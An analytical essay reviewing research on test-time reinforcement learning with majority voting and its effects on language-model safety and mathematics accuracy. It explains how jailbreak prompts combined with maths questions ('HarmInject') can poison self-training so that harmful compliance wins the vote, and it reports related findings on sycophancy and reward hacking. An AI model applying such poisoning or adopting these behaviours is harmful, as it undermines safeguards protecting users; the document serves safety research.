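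Khattar and colleagues could reply that a model that already gives harmful responses 90% of the time has little room to get worse. But sharpening should still have raised that rate quickly. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and one exact step of the sharpening formula with β equal to 1 would raise them to 24 to 1, a rate of 96%. After many votes on similar prompts, the rate should have been close to 100% if harmful responses were winning the votes. Instead it fell by two points, which is too small a change to interpret but is hard to reconcile with strong amplification.

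### How refusals can win with a minority of the votes

What the program counts helps explain the asymmetry. For a mathematics problem, it counts the boxed answer. A response to a jailbreak prompt usually has no final answer, so in these experiments the program used the last token of the response instead. Khattar and colleagues argue that this favours refusals. A model tends to refuse in the same few stock phrases, so many refusals give the same label. Harmful responses vary much more in their last tokens, so their votes are split among many labels.

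Suppose a model writes 32 responses to a jailbreak prompt, of which 20 are harmful and 12 are refusals. If the refusals all end the same way and the harmful responses all end differently, the refusal ending wins the vote with 12 votes, while each harmful ending gets one. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each refusal gets an advantage of +1.29 and each harmful response gets −0.77. The update makes every harmful response less likely, even though the model complied most of the time. Refusals are then a little more common at the next vote, which increases their lead.

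In practice, some harmful responses will end the same way, but the example shows how a model that complies with three prompts in four could learn to refuse nearly all of them. That would explain the fall from 74% to zero. "Amplification" here therefore means reinforcing the most common extracted label, which need not come from the most common kind of behaviour. The algorithm could also reinforce harmful responses if something about a set of prompts led the model to give those responses the same ending.

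Khattar and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the workshop paper does not report counts of the extracted tokens or how often refusals won the vote. Refusals and harmful answers can both end with a full stop. If the program extracts the full stop, both kinds of response count as the same answer and earn the same reward. If every response ends that way, all the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. Researchers could check whether refusals win these votes by logging the extracted labels.

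Other research supports the idea that refusals resemble one another. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's choice of each token, across 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Safe responses had lower average entropy than harmful ones in all four models tested. The averages were 0.48 and 1.16 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.65 and 1.02 for Qwen2.5-7B, which had the smallest gap. A model that is more certain of its wording will repeat itself more often, including at the end of its responses, though entropy does not measure endings specifically.

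Shen and colleagues then turned this difference into a training method. They used GRPO on 15,000 unlabelled prompts to reward the responses with the lowest entropy. The share of jailbreak attempts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of attack, rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Random rewards raised it only to 85.2%, and rewarding high entropy lowered it to 72.1%, so the gain came from rewarding confidence rather than from further training alone. Shen and colleagues intended their method as a defence, but majority voting on jailbreak prompts may have produced a similar effect by accident.

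Shen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the missing KL penalty could make a model worse at other tasks. With a very weak penalty, their model resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its score fell by 5.6 points on a general reasoning benchmark and by 3.7 on a coding test. They attribute this to overfitting to refusals, and they note that models trained for too long sometimes refused harmless questions.

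### Rewarding agreement does not always make models safer

Training a model on its own consistent responses does not necessarily make it safer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that push a model to agree with itself. They applied these methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave, in a total of 602 runs. None of the methods was TTRL, but the question was similar, namely whether self-agreement strengthens or weakens a bad habit.

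The effect varied by habit. Reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task, became rarer in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, a general tendency to misbehave that follows training on a narrow kind of bad advice, became rarer in 72%. Sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer, became rarer in only 25% and usually became more common. A fourth habit, relying on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, became rarer about as often as it became more common.

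Africa and Mani found that sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely. Refusals and harmful answers differ in a similar way. On this view, self-agreement favours whichever behaviour takes the same form every time, whether or not it is desirable.

Some of their further tests complicate the parallel. When they trained models on a single response per prompt, with no choosing between candidates, reward hacking still declined in 70% of runs, but sycophancy no longer rose. They concluded that selection causes the rise in sycophancy, whereas the other habits weaken mainly because training on a model's own text shifts its responses in general. Some of the fall in attack success rates under TTRL could likewise come mainly from this general shift rather than from the vote. Training on the same jailbreak prompts with randomly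 chosen winners would test this. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test with random rewards, and the small effect they found favours the vote as the cause, but they used a different reward and different prompts.

In the same experiments, Africa and Mani also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 before consistency training on the models' own outputs to 0.113 after it, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. These results may differ from those of the TTRL experiment because of the training prompts. The jailbreak prompts in the TTRL experiment produced refusals that the update could reinforce, while Africa and Mani's prompts concerned other tasks and rarely gave the models reason to refuse.

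### Another extraction rule and smaller numbers of prompts

If the last token decides the vote, a different extraction rule should change the result. The preprint includes a preliminary test in which the program looks for a number and records an empty answer if it finds none. Attack success rates fell more under this rule, though not for both models on every collection of jailbreaks.

The arithmetic of GRPO may explain this. Refusals seldom contain numbers, so nearly all of them get the empty label. Harmful responses often contain numbered steps or quantities, so they get a number as their label. If the empty label wins the majority vote, the update makes refusals more likely and harmful responses that contain numbers less likely. A harmful response without a number gets the same label and reward as a refusal. If no response contains a number, the vote is unanimous and the update changes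 nothing.

If this explanation is right, the strength of the effect depends on how often a model's harmful answers include numbers. That could easily vary between models and types of jailbreak, which would explain the uneven results. The preprint leaves the question to future work. Still, the test shows that a detail of the software that reads answers to mathematics problems can affect how much a model's safety changes.

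The researchers used the same rule to vary the number of injected prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mixtures in which the number of JailbreakV-28k prompts ranged from 5% to 60% of the size of the AMC set, or roughly four to 50 prompts. The attack success rate on held-out prompts fell further as the number of injected prompts rose.

This trend is some of the better evidence that the injected prompts cause the change. Drift from the mathematics problems, such as the 30-point fall in Llama-3B's control run, should not grow with the number of jailbreak prompts. But the trend comes from one model and one collection, under a different rule from the main experiment. It also provides no evidence about harmfulness amplification, since this model mostly refused JailbreakV-28k prompts from the start.

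### What an average rate leaves out

The theory of sharpening applies to one prompt at a time, whereas an attack success rate is an average over many prompts. A model with a rate of 22% refuses most of the time overall, but refusals may not win the vote on every prompt.

To simplify, suppose that every response votes for either "refuse" or "comply", and that training continues until each prompt always gets its majority response. A starting rate of 22% is compatible with very different endings:

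- The model complies 22% of the time on every prompt. Refusals win every vote, and the rate falls to zero.
- The model always complies with 22% of the prompts and never with the rest. Every vote is already unanimous, and the rate stays at 22%.
- The model complies 70% of the time on three-tenths of the prompts, and about 1.4% of the time on the others. Harmful responses win on those three-tenths, and the rate rises to 30%.

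The same average can therefore lead to safety amplification, no change or harmfulness amplification. This is also true for a model that starts at 82% or 90%. Calling a model "relatively safe" or "vulnerable" based on its average doesn't show what its votes will reward.

If a model complies with a jailbreak prompt about half the time, the sampling error that Wang and colleagues describe may determine which behaviour the early updates reinforce, so two runs with the same data could end differently.

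Khattar and colleagues also measured the attack success rate on prompts on which no vote had been taken, so their results can't come from sharpening on the test prompts themselves. Training on one jailbreak prompt has to change the model's response to another, which requires the gradients for refusing the two prompts to point in broadly the same direction.

Refusing seems likely to transfer in this way because the same short apology fits almost any harmful request, while a detailed answer to one request helps little with an unrelated one. This advantage doesn't depend on votes or last tokens. A general willingness to comply could also spread between prompts, as the rise from 82% to 94% may show, but the model would have to learn it from responses with less in common.

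Shen and colleagues observed refusals transfer to jailbreaks that were less like the training prompts. They trained on a general collection of safety-related prompts and tested on 20 kinds of jailbreak. The hardest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to resist was an automated random search, from the same line of work that produced Llama Artifacts. The newly trained model resisted it over 90% of the time, compared with only 37% for the baselines. Strengthening a model's refusals on other prompts can therefore make it much safer against jailbreaks that usually succeed. The fall from 74% to zero may be an example of this.

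A direct test of the amplification claim would track each training prompt separately, recording how often the model complied at the start and end of training and which kind of response won the vote. If training amplifies existing behaviour, the model should end up complying more often with prompts that initially drew mostly harmful responses, even in a run where average compliance falls. The published averages can't show whether this happened.

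### How much weight the numbers can bear

A rate may also fall to zero because the model has started producing gibberish, which the judge classifies as safe. Checking for gibberish matters most for the drop from 74% to zero.

The workshop runs show signs of wider damage. After training with jailbreak prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at most 5.7% of the AMC problems, and it solved none in the Llama Artifacts run. Its attack success rate in that run remained high, so a model can lose its ability to solve mathematics problems and still write text that the judge considers harmful. The workshop paper contains no sample responses and no separate count of refusals. A count showing that refusals rose as harmful responses fell would have ruled out collapse.

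The preprint's tables also give different initial attack success rates for the same model and jailbreak collection. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's initial AMC figure is 8.2% in Khattar and colleagues' poster and 6.5% in the preprint. Random sampling or changes in the evaluation between versions could explain these differences, which matter little for a fall of 74 points but a great deal for a change of two.

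Khattar and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their curves have no error bars. Zuo and colleagues did repeat one mathematics experiment. According to their project page, three independent runs on AIME 2024 reached 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. But accuracy on a fixed set of problems may vary much less between runs than refusals do. Africa and Mani ran most of their experiments with five random seeds, and the changes varied so much that the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect. They mainly reported how often a habit got better or worse. Judged against that variation, a single run that goes from 82% to 94% is weak evidence for harmfulness amplification.

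The general fall in attack success rates is less likely to be noise. Of the 14 rates that changed, 13 fell. If rises and falls were equally likely and the results were independent, at least 13 falls would occur about once in 1,000 tries. The results are not independent, because they share models and jailbreak collections, but a fall this consistent is still unlikely to be chance. It is unclear how much of it is due to the injected prompts, because rates can also fall with mathematics alone.

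All five models have at most eight billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. Africa and Mani made a few exploratory runs on models with 70 billion weights, using one seed each. Consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment in these models, but it increased reward hacking, which it had usually reduced in the smaller ones.

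## Two cases in which models that mostly refused became more compliant

When Khattar and colleagues added jailbreak prompts to the mathematics problems, models that mostly refused jailbreaks nearly always refused more by the end of training. But the same models became more willing to comply with jailbreaks they had usually refused when they were trained on ordinary, harmless instructions, or on prompts that each combined a jailbreak with a mathematics question.

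### Fifty ordinary instructions

In the first experiment, Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of everyday requests to chatbots. They trained all five models on these and the AMC problems for 350 steps, then tested them on held-out prompts from JailbreakV-28k. The table compares the final attack success rates, in per cent, with those after training on mathematics alone and after training on mathematics plus JailbreakV-28k prompts.

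| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With ordinary instructions | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27 | 24 | 38 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22 | 21 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 9 | 7 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4–5 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With the ordinary instructions, the rates rose by 11, 3, 13, 16 and 2 points. The 2- and 3-point rises are too small to interpret, since single readings moved by more than that in the runs on mathematics alone. If each reading used about 100 prompts, chance would produce an 11-point change at Qwen-0.5B's level about one time in ten, but would seldom produce the 13- and 16-point rises in the two small Llama models.

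The pattern across the table is more convincing than any single rise. In all five models, the run with ordinary instructions ended with the highest rate of the three. If the training data made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 240 tries. Khattar and colleagues tried only one quantity of instructions, so it is unclear whether more would have a larger effect.

### What the vote could have rewarded

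Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewards models for following instructions, which makes them more willing to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. The result fits this explanation, but it's hard to see how the reward could have worked that way.

An open-ended reply has no natural final answer to vote on, unlike the mathematics and science questions on which Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL. If the prompt asks for a cover letter, the last token may be a full stop, a bracket or part of a signature, so two good letters can get different labels and a bad letter can get the same label as a good one.

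If several endings are about equally common, chance can determine which one wins the vote. This is the sampling error Wang and colleagues describe. The next vote on the same instruction may then reward an ending that the last one penalised.

GRPO poses a further difficulty because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose all 32 letters follow the instruction, and 24 of them end with a full stop. Those 24 each get an advantage of +0.58 and the other eight each get −1.73, for totals of +13.9 and −13.9. Since both groups complied equally and the totals cancel, the update does not favour complying overall. The reward can favour compliance only if some replies refuse or hedge and then lose the vote. Refusals of harmless instructions should be rare, and when they do occur, their stock endings should help them win the vote, according to Khattar and colleagues' own explanation of why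 refusals spread so easily.

It is therefore unclear what the training rewarded. Training a model on its own replies to ordinary requests could make it more likely to answer requests in general, whichever replies win the vote, so the vote may not have caused the increase in compliance. Africa and Mani's consistency training had a similar effect, using prompts that seldom called for a refusal.

Khattar and colleagues could separate these explanations by repeating the experiment with randomly chosen winners. If attack success rates still rose, the vote would not be the cause. They could also withhold the reward whenever the winning label isn't a number, which would stop the instructions from influencing the weights. They tested such a filter, but only on data containing jailbreak prompts.

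### Harmless fine-tuning as a precedent

Khattar and colleagues point out that their result agrees with earlier research on ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two models that refused nearly all harmful requests and trained them on popular sets of harmless instructions and answers. One pass through the Alpaca set raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Another set, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect on both. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses.

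Those models are now old, and more recent results differ on how large the effect is. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. But in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the same model still refused almost everything after training on 1,000 Alpaca examples. Its responses to one benchmark averaged 1.13 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Two other recent models averaged 1.04 and 1.00.

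The difference may be partly due to how much of the model the training can change. Guo and colleagues got their 75.4% attack success rate by updating all the weights. When they instead trained LoRA weights on 100 examples, the rate was 2.4%, lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, it reached 44.8%. The pattern was similar but weaker in a Qwen model with seven billion weights, where the rate was 63.6% after full training on 100 examples, 4.5% after LoRA training on 100, and 9.1% after LoRA training on 5,000.

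Khattar and colleagues used LoRA for their TTRL runs, so the closer comparison is with Guo and colleagues' LoRA results, which suggest that training on 50 harmless instructions should have done little damage. The comparison is still loose, because the TTRL runs used each instruction about 21 times, while Guo and colleagues made only five passes over their data.

Fine-tuning also differs from TTRL in that somebody supplies the answers. Several experiments suggest that the damage depends on how much these answers differ from what the model would have written. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuning on 3,000 random Dolly examples raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2.1% to 12.7%. The rate rose to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, and to 5.8% with those that had moderate gradients. The examples with large gradients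 were often questions with very short answers, where the model would have written much longer ones.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a more specific version of this idea. They reworded harmless instructions so that a model tended to refuse them, then paired them with the original harmless answers. Training on 1,000 of these pairs raised the average harm score on the same benchmark to between 2.08 and 2.82 in the three models. None of the training examples was harmful, but they taught the models to answer requests they would otherwise have refused, including harmful ones.

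In a follow-up, they made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers but wording that the model refused more or less often:

| Refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The score before training was 1.01. Each version was run only once, but the trend is consistent, and this comparison isolates the effect of the initial refusals better than comparing different datasets could.

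If this account is right, ordinary instructions should weaken refusals only when a model refuses some of those instructions before training. TTRL makes the change harder because it supplies no answer to replace the refusal. The model has to write a compliant reply itself, and that reply has to win the vote. Checking how often the five models refused the 50 UltraFeedback instructions before training would show whether their refusals could have weakened this way.

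Studies of training on mathematics also suggest that the supplied answers matter for safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning LoRA weights on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports a direct comparison in which fine-tuning on supplied solutions raised the rate of harmful responses by about 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning with checked answers lowered it by about three. TTRL on AMC alone is similar to the reinforcement learning in that comparison, since the models learn from their own responses.

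The UltraFeedback runs don't fit this division. The models in those runs also learned from their own responses, but they became more harmful. This is less surprising given that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models more harmful, but the two effects probably have different causes.

### Why so few prompts can move refusals either way

In the table above, only fifty prompts moved several models a long way in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues' experiments help explain this. They compared the internal activity of a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that had received extra safety training with that of the same model after training on 100 Alpaca examples. When the Alpaca-trained model was given a harmful request, the signal for a refusal still built up through its layers, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it near the output.

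The researchers then copied the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one, just before the first word of the response. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. Evidently, the damaged model could still recognise harmful requests, and the training had mainly changed how it responded to them.

Such a change should be easy to undo, and it was. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of harmful requests followed by refusals brought the attack success rate back to zero. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 such refusal examples were enough.

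TTRL changes the weights in a different way, but it may alter refusals just as easily. If so, training on about 50 jailbreak prompts that the model mostly refuses could make it refuse more in general, and training on a similar number of ordinary requests could make it refuse less. The Llama-3.2-1B results are consistent with this. Its compliance rate started at 9%, then fell to 2% after training on the jailbreak prompts and rose to 22% after training on the ordinary requests.

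### A harmful request and a mathematics question in one prompt

The ordinary instructions weakened refusals unintentionally, but Khattar and colleagues also tried to weaken them deliberately, using prompts they call HarmInject. Each one combines a jailbreak prompt with an AMC question and asks the model to answer both.

Khattar and colleagues trained models on these prompts for 250 steps and tested them on held-out JailbreakV-28k prompts, which contain no mathematics question. In the workshop version of the paper, the attack success rate rose from 23% to nearly 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from about 1% to 45% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The preprint also reports a rise for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models reached these rates during training, and neither version tabulates final rates for this experiment. Accuracy on AMC also fell.

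The comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is the most informative because the model and the source of the harmful requests stayed the same. When Khattar and colleagues added JailbreakV-28k prompts to the training data as separate items, the model's attack success rate fell from 22% to 10%. The rate rose by about 12 points when they instead attached prompts from that collection to mathematics questions.

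One possible reason is how votes are counted. Harmful responses to a plain jailbreak prompt differ in their text, so their votes are split. When the prompt also includes a mathematics question, the program extracts the answer to that question, so responses with completely different harmful text can count as votes for the same answer.

Suppose a model writes 32 responses, and six refuse completely and end the same way while 26 comply. If the prompt is a plain jailbreak and every harmful response ends differently, the refusals win with six votes. If it is a combined prompt and ten of the 26 compliant responses give the same number, that number wins with ten votes, whether or not it is correct. Each of those ten responses gets an advantage of +1.48, and the other 22 get −0.67. The advantages sum to +4.0 for the compliant responses and −4.0 for the refusals. The update makes everything in the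 ten winning responses more likely, including the harmful text.

### When a correct refusal would protect the model

A model that refused the harmful request but still solved the mathematics problem would earn the same reward as one that complied and solved it. The attack works only if responses that comply are more likely to contain the winning number than those that don't.

The sharpening formula makes this precise. Let c be 1 for a response that complies with the harmful request and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w = e^(r/β) be the factor by which the reward r multiplies a response's probability. After one exact step, the share of compliant responses changes by

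Cov(c, w) / E[w]

The numerator is the covariance of c and w, which is positive if compliant responses earn the reward more often than others. E[w] is the average of w. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* uses the same relation, with safety in place of c, to limit how much a model's safety can drift.

For example, suppose that 30% of responses comply with the harmful request, and 60% of those give the winning number. Only 20% of the other responses give it, because many refusals reject the whole prompt. With β equal to 1, one step raises the compliant share from 30% to 39%, even though most responses refused. If both groups gave the winning number equally often, the covariance would be zero and the share would stay at 30%.

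For ordinary mathematics problems, getting the answer right probably has little connection to being willing to cause harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* proves that safety stays the same when the two are independent. A combined prompt is meant to make them depend on each other, so this guarantee no longer applies.

Khattar and colleagues don't report how often their models refused only the harmful half of a prompt. That rate would show how strongly the reward favoured compliance. It would also indicate whether teaching models to refuse part of a prompt and answer the rest could weaken the attack.

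### Exchanging the jailbreak collections

The results so far used JailbreakV-28k for the Qwen models' combined prompts and Llama Artifacts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In an appendix to the preprint, Khattar and colleagues swapped the two collections, using Llama Artifacts for the larger Qwen model and JailbreakV-28k for the Llama model. They again tested on JailbreakV-28k.

| Model | Source of the jailbreak prompts | Initial rate on that source | Rate on JailbreakV-28k during training |
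|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | JailbreakV-28k | 22% | 23% to nearly 35% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama Artifacts | 76–82% | no rise |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama Artifacts | 90% | about 1% to 45% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | JailbreakV-28k | 1% | modest rise until about step 100, then back to baseline |

The attack therefore produced a lasting rise in only two of these four pairings. The main text presents the two that worked, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is.

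The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct make sense if refusals and shared numbers compete for votes. The model complied with 90% of the Llama Artifacts prompts, so few refusals competed with a shared number. It refused 99% of the JailbreakV-28k prompts. If many of those refusals rejected the whole combined prompt, their stock ending could have won the vote and kept compliance from rising.

The same reasoning doesn't explain Qwen's results. Qwen complied with about four in five Llama Artifacts prompts, so compliance should have won easily and spread, but its compliance rate on JailbreakV-28k didn't rise. The rate did rise when JailbreakV-28k prompts were used instead, even though Qwen refused most of them when they appeared alone. What Qwen learned from Llama Artifacts may not have carried over to a different collection, but Llama-3-8B's increase to 45% did require learning to carry over between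 the two.

The combined format may itself change how often a model complies. Khattar and colleagues describe Qwen as highly susceptible to combined prompts, which would explain the rise with JailbreakV-28k. But they don't report an attack success rate for those prompts, so the initial rates in the table are only a rough guide to how the models responded during training.

The 45% figure also lacks a control. In the earlier runs with plain Llama Artifacts prompts, Khattar and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on more prompts from that collection but didn't report its rate on JailbreakV-28k. Training on the plain prompts might have raised that rate too, in which case the mathematics question would explain less of the increase. The increase is far too large to be sampling noise in the test, but it comes from a single run.

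### Which existing behaviour grows

These experiments contradict the claim that TTRL amplifies existing behaviour, if "existing behaviour" means a model's usual response to the test prompts. All five models in the UltraFeedback experiment initially refused at least 73% of the JailbreakV-28k prompts, and all finished with higher attack success rates. The three models in the main combined-prompt runs also mostly refused at first and became more compliant.

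Khattar and colleagues state the rule in terms of the injected prompts, and this version fits the results better. When the models trained on ordinary instructions, they presumably followed nearly all of them, and compliance spread to jailbreaks. They mostly refused the plain JailbreakV-28k prompts, so training on those spread refusals instead. With the combined prompts, the responses that won the vote probably answered both halves. In both cases, training amplified the models' compliance with the training prompts, even though they usually refused the test prompts.

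Even this version of the rule can't reliably predict the result of a run. It predicts that Qwen's combined prompts from Llama Artifacts would make the model more harmful, but they didn't. The smallest Qwen model's fall from 74% to zero with plain Llama Artifacts prompts doesn't fit the rule either. The rule also doesn't explain how compliance could grow from ordinary instructions that every response already follows.

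A better prediction would require comparing how often the winning and losing responses to each training prompt comply, since the vote can only reinforce a difference between them. It would also require measuring how far a change on those prompts carries over to others. A safety test before deployment measures neither. Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have looked almost immune to JailbreakV-28k on such a test, but training on combined prompts from another collection raised its attack success rate to 45%.

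## The loss of reasoning ability, or "reasoning tax"

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is meant to make a model better at the problems it trains on. When Khattar and colleagues added other prompts to the mathematics problems, the models lost some or all of that improvement, a loss they call the reasoning tax. This tax appeared whether the added prompts made a model safer or more harmful. The Qwen models usually still improved, but by less. Most of the Llama models finished no better at mathematics than they started, and a few could hardly solve any problems.

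### Measuring the loss

Khattar and colleagues test each model on the same 83 AMC problems it trains on. The model writes 16 responses to each problem, and its accuracy is the share of those 1,328 responses that reach the correct answer. The effect of the injected prompts is then

δ = accuracy after TTRL with injected prompts − accuracy after the same TTRL without them

A negative δ is a reasoning tax. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had an accuracy of 24.0% before training, 37.7% after training on AMC alone, and 35.0% after training on AMC mixed with JailbreakV-28k prompts. Its δ is 35.0 − 37.7 = −2.7, a tax of 2.7 percentage points, even though the mixed training raised its accuracy by 11 points.

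The table gives accuracy in per cent for all five models, with δ in brackets.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.0 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| AMC alone | 14.8 | 37.7 | 10.8 | 31.5 | 14.0 |
| AMC and JailbreakV-28k | 10.7 (−4.1) | 35.0 (−2.7) | 6.1 (−4.7) | 18.1 (−13.4) | 9.0 (−5.0) |
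| AMC and WildJailbreak | 13.0 (−1.8) | 32.3 (−5.4) | 1.2 (−9.6) | 20.5 (−11.0) | 6.2 (−7.8) |
| AMC and Llama Artifacts | 13.3 (−1.5) | 36.0 (−1.7) | 1.2 (−9.6) | 21.7 (−9.8) | 0.0 (−14.0) |

The losses range from 1.5 to 14.0 points and average 6.8, but they differ by model family. The Qwen models lost 2.9 points on average and still finished above their starting accuracy in all six results. The Llama models lost 9.4 points on average and finished below their starting accuracy in eight of nine.

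Three of those eight results are only 0.1 to 0.3 points below the starting score, a difference chance could easily produce with 1,328 responses. In these runs, the model had learned nothing. The clear declines were in Llama-3.2-1B, which fell from 6.2% to 1.2% in two runs; Llama-3.2-3B with JailbreakV-28k prompts; and Llama-3-8B, which stopped solving any problems.

### Ordinary instructions and combined prompts

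Harmful prompts are not necessary for the loss. Khattar and colleagues also measured accuracy after training with the 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback:

| Model | AMC alone | With ordinary instructions | Loss | Loss with JailbreakV-28k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 14.8 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 37.7 | 33.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 11.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
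| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.5 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The average loss was 5.1 points, compared with 6.0 for the JailbreakV-28k prompts. For the two smaller Llama models, the two kinds of prompt caused almost exactly the same loss. Khattar and colleagues point to earlier research in which models that got better at following instructions got worse at reasoning. That explanation only works if the training improved instruction-following, and there is little reason to expect a vote on the last token of a cover letter to do that.

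Combined prompts, which pair a harmful request with an AMC question, hurt accuracy more. In their workshop paper, Khattar and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct finished at 19.1%, a loss of 18.6 points, the largest in either version of the study. This is also the only reported result in which a Qwen model finished below its starting accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct finished at 3.3%, compared with 10.8% after training on AMC alone.

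When Khattar and colleagues swapped the jailbreak collections used in these prompts, neither model had a lasting rise in attack success rate, but their accuracy on AMC still did not improve. Every AMC question in these runs was attached to a jailbreak, so the models did not practice on plain mathematics problems. That alone might explain some of why accuracy did not improve.

### Whether the comparison is fair

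Adding prompts to the data also reduces how much a model trains on mathematics. An ordinary run of 250 steps makes about 24 passes through the 83 problems. Khattar and colleagues extended the runs with injected prompts to 350 steps to compensate, but those runs make only about 21 passes through the larger set. Matching the 24 passes would have taken about 400 steps.

If accuracy rose steadily throughout training, 13% less practice would reduce Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's 13.7-point gain by about 13%, or 1.7 points, which is its entire loss with the Llama Artifacts prompts. The true effect is probably smaller because gains usually slow late in training, but the smallest losses in the table may still have little to do with the content of the injected prompts. The larger Llama losses need another explanation, because even no practice at all would leave a model at its starting accuracy, not below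 it.

In another run that supports this, Khattar and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model with JailbreakV-28k prompts but withheld the reward whenever the winning answer wasn't a number. The jailbreak prompts stayed in the data but mostly stopped affecting the weights, and the reasoning tax disappeared.

The baselines for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are uncertain. Its accuracy after training on AMC alone is 14.0% in the jailbreak results but 11.0% in the results for ordinary instructions. If 11.0% is correct, the model's three losses from jailbreak prompts shrink to 2.0, 4.8 and 11.0 points, and the average loss over all 15 results falls to 6.2 points. If 14.0% is correct, its loss from ordinary instructions grows from 1.5 to 4.5 points. The only Llama result above the starting accuracy is also doubtful, because at 9.0% it barely exceeds the 8.2% starting accuracy on Khattar and colleagues'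 poster.

All the losses for a model also share one baseline, so a lucky baseline run would inflate them all. Wang and colleagues trained two of the same models on the same 83 problems with nothing injected, which provides a partial check. Their Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 22.0% to 33.6%. Against that baseline, two of the model's three original results with jailbreak prompts would count as improvements. Wang and colleagues sampled and trained somewhat differently, so their figure can't replace the original one, but it shows how much the small Qwen losses depend on a single baseline run.

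The evidence of losses is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B. This model reached 29.9% in Wang and colleagues' run, close to the 31.5% that Khattar and colleagues report. Its results with injected prompts were lower, between 16.9% and 21.7%. The extra steps in the mixed runs are unlikely to have caused the decline, because Wang and colleagues still found a large gain after 80 passes through the problems.

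Differences of a few points between jailbreak collections mean very little, because the losses also shifted by several points between the two versions of the study. In the workshop version, where every run lasted 250 steps, the accuracies Khattar and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct imply losses of 8.1 points with JailbreakV-28k, 5.2 with Llama Artifacts and 2.2 with WildJailbreak. Longer training should have reduced all three. In the longer runs, the first two losses were only 2.7 and 1.7, but the WildJailbreak loss was 5.4, the largest of the three.

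### Stock phrases in place of solutions

Khattar and colleagues read responses from the runs with jailbreak prompts and found the same phrases in answers to many different problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct often opened its solutions with nearly identical words. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained with WildJailbreak prompts, frequently wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", even when the answer was different. The researchers attribute the reasoning tax to a collapse in entropy, in which the updates concentrate probability on a few phrases that are easy to produce. The model uses the same weights to solve the AMC problems, so the phrases appear there too and displace work on the problem.

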